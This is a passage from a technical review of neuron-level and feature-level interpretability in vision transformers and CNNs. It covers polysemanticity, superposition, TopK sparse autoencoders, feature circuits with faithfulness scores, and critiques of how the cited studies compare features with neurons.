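RepDecompose treats each convolutional block as a single piece, so for MaxViT it doesn't show what each convolutional channel contributes. It also leaves out contributions that pass through later layers. An MLP's output is a sum over its hidden units, so the same algorithm could split it further. For the last block of Swin, the result would be the formula given earlier.

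There is very little direct evidence about single units in these models. Neither study tests descriptions of individual hidden units in CoAtNet, MobileViT, MaxViT or Swin. The reasons for interpreting their hidden MLP units and widened convolutional channels come from how the models compute and from results on plain ViTs and CNNs. The controls with shuffled descriptions and rotated channels are especially important here because there are no established scores to compare results with.

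## When single neurons are the wrong unit

Some channels have no good short description because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these channels *polysemantic*, and channels that respond to one thing *monosemantic*. Papers on this problem usually compare a model's *neurons*, which are its own channels, with *features*, which are directions that a second network learns from the model's activations.

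### Three concepts in two channels

*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives two possible causes. The concepts may lie along directions that don't match the channels, as in the rotated stream described earlier, where both channels responded to dogs and to lawns. Rotating back solves that problem. The layer may also represent more concepts than it has channels, which is known as *superposition* and can't be fixed by any rotation.

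Suppose a layer with two channels has to represent dogs, grass and cars. It can give each concept its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two.

| Picture | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Grass | −0.87 | 0.50 |
| Car | 0 | −1 |

Channel 2 has the same value for dogs and grass, so its exemplars will include both. A later layer can still tell them apart. It detects dogs by multiplying each activation by the matching component of the dog direction, adding the products and replacing a negative sum with zero. A dog gives 0.87 · 0.87 + 0.50 · 0.50 = 1, and grass gives −0.5, which becomes 0. This method becomes less reliable as more concepts appear in one picture.

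| In the picture | Activations | Dog score | Grass score | Car score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0.87, 0.50) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog and grass | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dog, grass and car | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When all three concepts are present, their activations cancel, and later layers receive the same input as if none were present. Superposition therefore works best when concepts rarely occur together. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) likewise found more polysemanticity in a toy model when the inputs were sparser. The best solution tended to represent the most important features separately, let less important ones share neurons, and ignore the least important. If vision models do the same, we can learn little from a layer's cleanest units about how it represents minor concepts.

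### Are ViT neurons more polysemantic than CNN channels?

According to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, they are. The researchers cite three works in support, but one is about language models and another about small artificial networks. Only *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* compares vision architectures. It represents each of a unit's exemplars by a vector $v_i$ from a model such as CLIP, splits the exemplars into two clusters $A$ and $B$, and computes

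$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1 - \cos\Big(\sum_{i \in A} v_i,\; \sum_{i \in B} v_i\Big)$$

A unit that responds to both dogs and cars scores high because the two sums point in different directions. A stripe detector whose exemplars show zebras and tents could also score high, although it responds only to stripes.

In SemanticLens, units in the second-to-last layer of ImageNet models had clearer exemplars in ResNets than in ViTs. The paper attributes this to the ReLU, which ties a high activation to a specific pattern and which ViTs often lack. If the ViT units came from the vector that enters the classification head, as in CoSy's comparison, no nonlinearity acted on those channels individually. Hidden MLP units do have a nonlinearity, so this result provides little evidence about them.

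Zimmermann and colleagues did sample ViT units from the feedforward layers, and found few significant differences between architectures. Their task can't settle the question either, because people can answer correctly even when a unit is polysemantic. If a unit's exemplars show five dogs and four cars, and one of the two new images shows a car, the choice is easy. Larger models in that study did not have clearer units, although they have more room for each feature to have its own unit.

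Polysemanticity also varies a lot within CNNs. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025), the median channel in the layer4 stage was more polysemantic than three quarters of the channels in layer3. In SemanticLens, a ResNet50 trained for longer had clearer units than the standard version, and the narrow ResNet18 had more polysemantic ones. A fair comparison of architectures must match depth, width and training. Until someone does this for hidden MLP units, the claim that ViT neurons are more polysemantic is plausible only for layers near the output.

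### The TopK sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the concepts' directions from activations alone. The common *TopK* version computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big) \qquad\qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is one token's activation vector, with 768 entries in ViT-B/16. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row for each of the $f$ features and is used to compute their scores. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction $\hat x$ is a weighted sum of at most $k$ directions plus a constant. Usually $f$ is several times the number of channels.

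Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \epsilon-\hat\epsilon\rVert^2 \qquad \text{with} \qquad \epsilon = x-\hat x$$

The second term asks features that have stopped responding to predict the remaining error $\epsilon$, which brings some of them back into use. A common measure of quality is the *fraction of variance unexplained*:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

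In the toy layer, an SAE with three features could use the dog, grass and car directions as both its rows and its columns. The picture of a dog on grass, (0, 1), gets the scores 0.5, 0.5 and −1. With $k=2$, the reconstruction is (0, 0.5) and the FVU is 0.25. With $k=1$, the SAE drops either the dog or the grass, and the FVU rises to 0.75. A smaller $k$ represents each vector with fewer features but discards more of it.

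### Training on CLS, patches or both

An SAE processes one vector at a time, so the analyst has to decide which tokens to train it on. The residual replacement study used all tokens, including DINOv2's registers. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) used only the CLS token for most experiments and two random tokens per image for the rest.

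Training an SAE on every token lets the same features describe both the patches and CLS, but CLS supplies only one in 197 training vectors. If the FVU were 0.10 for patches and 0.90 for CLS, the average would still be 0.104. Because an SAE could reconstruct CLS very badly and still have an excellent average, reports should list the FVU separately for CLS and for high-norm tokens.

Training an SAE on only the CLS token takes much less storage. For the roughly 1.28 million ImageNet training images, one layer's 768 channels at 2 bytes per value take up about 2 GB for CLS and 387 GB for all tokens. But an SAE trained on CLS describes only the model's summary of the image. Using it to draw maps over patches would require checking that it also reconstructs patch tokens.

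Pooling matters even more for features than for channels, because TopK sets most features to zero at most tokens. Averaging over tokens therefore hides many features, so the maximum over patches is the better default for choosing exemplars. The residual replacement study uses the mean to trace connections between features.

### Features and neurons in blind ratings

The residual replacement study offers the broadest comparison of features and neurons in ViTs. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of a supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 ViT-B/14. For each layer, they chose the number of features ($f$) and the number active per token ($k$) to keep the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) below 0.15. Deeper layers generally needed a larger $f$ or $k$ to meet this limit, except near the output.

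They then annotated 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total, which implies 33 layers, or 11 for each 12-block model. Early features captured mostly colours, lines and other simple patterns, and later ones captured objects and their parts. A feature in layer 5, for instance, responded to the foreheads of many different animals. In the second layer of the supervised model, each curve detector preferred a particular angle, and together they covered the full range of angles. The annotation scheme had categories for polysemantic and uninterpretable features, so the method doesn't guarantee that every feature has a clear meaning.

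To compare features with neurons, the researchers rated 640 visualisations per layer, drawn at random from both, without knowing which was which. They scored each visualisation 1 if it was interpretable, 0.5 if it might be and 0 if it was not. Sixteen students with no background in interpretability research rated them in the same way. Both groups found features significantly more interpretable than neurons in every layer. Scores were lower in the middle layers, where some features represented abstract things such as the gap between two objects.

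These ratings show that people saw a common theme in the exemplars, but not that the theme predicts the feature's activation on new images. More importantly, the study doesn't precisely define its "neurons". They are almost certainly the residual stream's 768 coordinates, since the SAEs decompose that stream and the neurons take the features' place in the comparisons.

As explained earlier, residual-stream channels are the units least likely to be individually meaningful, and their top exemplars show only half of their range. The result is good evidence that learned directions are better units than these channels, but the test did not include hidden MLP units. Adding hidden MLP units and randomly rotated channels to the blind test would show how much of the learned directions' advantage remains.

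### Circuits made of features

A *circuit* is a set of units in successive layers that together account for much of a prediction. The residual replacement model builds one for a single image by working backwards:

1. In the last layer, select the $k$ features that contribute most to the score of the target class.
2. For every feature $u$ in the layer before, estimate how much it contributes through each selected feature $d$, and add up these contributions.
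3. Keep the $k$ features with the highest totals, and repeat until the first layer.

(In these steps, $k$ is the size of the circuit in each layer, not the SAE's limit.) The estimate in step 2 is

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

where $m$ is the target class score minus the average over all classes, and $u'$ is the feature's median activation in the dataset. If $u$ is 4 and its median is 1, each unit of $u$ raises $d$ by 0.5, and each unit of $d$ raises $m$ by 0.2, then $u$ contributes 0.2 · 0.5 · 3 = 0.3 through $d$. Gradients in ViTs are noisy, so the researchers also corrected them with a method called LibraGrad.

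*Faithfulness* measures how much of the class score a circuit $C$ preserves:

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

$G$ is the full set of units and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. If the score is 10 with all units, 2 with none and 8 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 75%. The table gives averages over 1,500 ImageNet validation images.

| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
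|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Selected neurons, ordinary gradients | 26.3% | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Selected neurons, corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected features, ordinary gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Selected features, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Features did better than neurons in all three models under both kinds of gradient. But for neurons in the supervised ViT, correcting the gradients added 35 percentage points, slightly more than the 33 gained by switching to features. A poor result for neurons can therefore come from how an analyst selected them.

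The 94.1% is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, from no units to the full set, so it doesn't describe one particular circuit. Anyone repeating the comparison should match the number of units rather than the percentage, because 10% of 3,072 features is 307 and 10% of 768 channels is 77.

The circuits can also include an *error term*, which is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct in a layer. Circuits made of neurons don't need one. The error term counts as a single node, but it can carry information from many directions at once. In one of the study's examples, it seemed to contribute a lot to new features in two of the layer transitions. Reporting the result without error nodes would show how much the named features explain by themselves.

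The example circuits are much easier to follow than lists of channels. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, features for green dominated the early layers, features for round shapes appeared in layer 6 and for round fruits in layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths appeared in layer 9. In a circuit for "freight car", a graffiti feature was one of the main contributors.

The researchers removed one such misleading feature for each of seven classes, then tested how well the model separated images with only the misleading cue from images of the actual class. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. Removing the best-matching neuron for each cue would have shown whether the SAE was necessary.

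### Monosemanticity in CLIP

Pach and colleagues compared features with CLIP's own neurons using a *monosemanticity score*, which is high if the images that activate a unit resemble one another. They rescaled each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1 and used DINOv2 to measure the similarity of every pair of images. The score is the average similarity over all pairs, weighted by the product of the unit's activations on the two images.

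The table shows the best score in several layers of CLIP ViT-L/14, read at the CLS token. These SAEs have as many features as the layer has channels, so extra width can't explain the difference. BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a batch rather than for each vector. The Matryoshka version must also reconstruct the vector from smaller subsets of its features.

| Layer | Best neuron | Best BatchTopK feature | Best Matryoshka feature |
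|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 17 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 22 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 23 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Final projection | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.82 |

The rescaling puts channels that take both positive and negative values at a large disadvantage, so the gap is less decisive than it looks. Suppose a channel is 1 on nine pictures of koalas, −1 on one other picture and 0 on the remaining 990. After rescaling, its value on those 990 pictures is 0.5, and their pairs dominate the average. If unrelated pictures have a similarity of 0, the channel scores almost 0, even though all of its exemplars show koalas. If the single −1 were 0, the score would be the koalas' similarity to one another, perhaps 0.9. An SAE feature that is zero on most images avoids this problem.

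In 1,000 questions, people judged which of two units had the more similar top 16 images. Their answers matched the score 79.0% of the time overall, and 93.5% of the time when the two units' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9. This supports using the score to rank sets of top images by similarity, but doesn't show how much of the neurons' low scores comes from their dense activations. The neurons were again residual-stream coordinates or projection outputs, not hidden MLP units.

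In the MICLIP experiments described earlier, removing five SAE features from a supervised ViT-B/16 could lower accuracy far more than removing five channels. Features can therefore have more influence than channels, but a feature's direction usually spreads over many channels, so removing it can change the stream much more than removing a channel does. Removing a random direction with equally large activations would be a useful control.

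Pach and colleagues also steered a language model connected to CLIP by changing one feature. Raising a "pencil" feature turned the model's poem about love into one about pencils. With a white input image, fixing a feature at a high value raised the similarity between the model's one-word answer and the feature's exemplars from 0.212 to 0.259. Correctly matched images and class names scored 0.283. They didn't compare this with steering by neurons.

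### Objections to SAE features

The most basic objection to SAEs is that they explain an approximation of the activations. Pach and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs for CLIP's final layer explained 31.3% of the variance with one active feature allowed, 66.8% with 20, and 74.9% with 50. The unexplained part may contain the information needed to recognize a rare class.

Low FVU can also be misleading. If 90% of each vector's squared length came from a constant shared by all tokens, an SAE that learned only this constant would have an FVU of 0.10 and pass the 0.15 cutoff. A better check is to compare the model's accuracy when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations with its accuracy when their average replaces them.

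Another objection is that SAE features may depend on chance. The residual replacement study cites *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) among several criticisms of SAEs. An analyst can measure this by training a second SAE with a different random seed and finding the direction in its dictionary most similar to each feature in the first. Features that recur are safer to report. Retraining the vision model would change its neurons too, but everyone who studies the same published weights has the same neurons.

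Dictionary size also affects which features an SAE learns. A small SAE might have one feature for dogs, while a larger one might have a feature for each breed. In Pach and colleagues' results, the best feature's score kept rising with width, but scores across the whole dictionary were highest at four times the layer's width. At much larger widths, they fell below those of an SAE no wider than the layer.

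The Matryoshka SAE is a partial solution. Pach and colleagues trained theirs to reconstruct the vector separately from the first 6.25% of the features, the first 18.75%, the first 43.75% and the full set. This encourages broad concepts in the smallest group and finer ones in the rest. It explained about 2 or 3 percentage points less of the variance than an ordinary SAE of the same width.

The limit on active features can also cause *feature absorption*. On a picture of a poodle, separate "dog" and "poodle" features would take up two of the $k$ places, while a poodle feature that includes the dog direction takes up only one. The SAE may therefore learn a "dog" feature that does not activate on poodles. Its exemplars would all show dogs, but removing it would not stop the model from recognising a poodle as a dog. Testing the description on held-out images would reveal the problem, because the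 feature would not activate on many pictures of dogs.

Finally, an SAE is another model to train, store and check. In the residual replacement study, training an SAE took 12 to 14 hours on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. That is manageable for one layer, but labelling and testing thousands of features can take far more resources than training.

*Transcoders* address another limitation of SAEs, which describe the activations at one site but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input using sparse features. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) used transcoders in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* to trace how CLIP and DINO connect concrete cues, such as fire, with abstract concepts, such as anger.

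Their transcoders kept 1,024 features active at once, which is more than the 768 channels in ViT-B/16's residual stream. Some features may still be polysemantic. Ding and colleagues label a feature that stands for both "red" and "circle" as "red" on images without a circle. Since a transcoder replaces the MLP, the natural baseline would be the MLP's own hidden units.

### When neurons remain the better unit

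For hidden MLP units, it makes sense to start with the neurons. Their activations are exact, and their output weights show what they add to the residual stream. Anyone with the same weights can check the result without a second network. For example, researchers found and edited the register neurons without an SAE. If a unit's description predicts its activations across the whole range, an SAE adds little.

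Features are the better choice in the residual stream, or when a hidden unit's exemplars fall into unrelated groups. They are also worth trying when removing all the units that match a concept fails to remove the concept. SemanticLens reports such a case, although in a CNN. The researchers removed 40 of 512 units from a skin cancer classifier because they were linked to artefacts such as rulers and reddened skin. Adding a red tint still lowered accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20%. Units with other labels may have kept some of the information, and a learned direction could capture it. Only retraining on altered images reduced the problem substantially.

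An analyst who has both an SAE and the model's weights can also test whether a feature is really a neuron in disguise. If $e_j$ is the feature's row in $W_{\text{enc}}$, then a hidden unit $n$ in the block just before the SAE, with activation $a_n$ and output weights $w_n$, adds

$$a_n\,(e_j \cdot w_n)$$

to the feature's score. If the SAE rescales its input, this number has to be divided by the same factor. Suppose a feature has a score of 2.5, and one unit has an activation of 4 and a product $e_j \cdot w_n$ of 0.5. That unit supplies 2 of the 2.5. If the same unit dominates on most of the feature's exemplars, the analyst can describe the neuron instead and avoid the SAE's reconstruction error. If dozens of units each supply a little, or most of the score comes from earlier blocks, no single neuron in that block can stand in for the feature.
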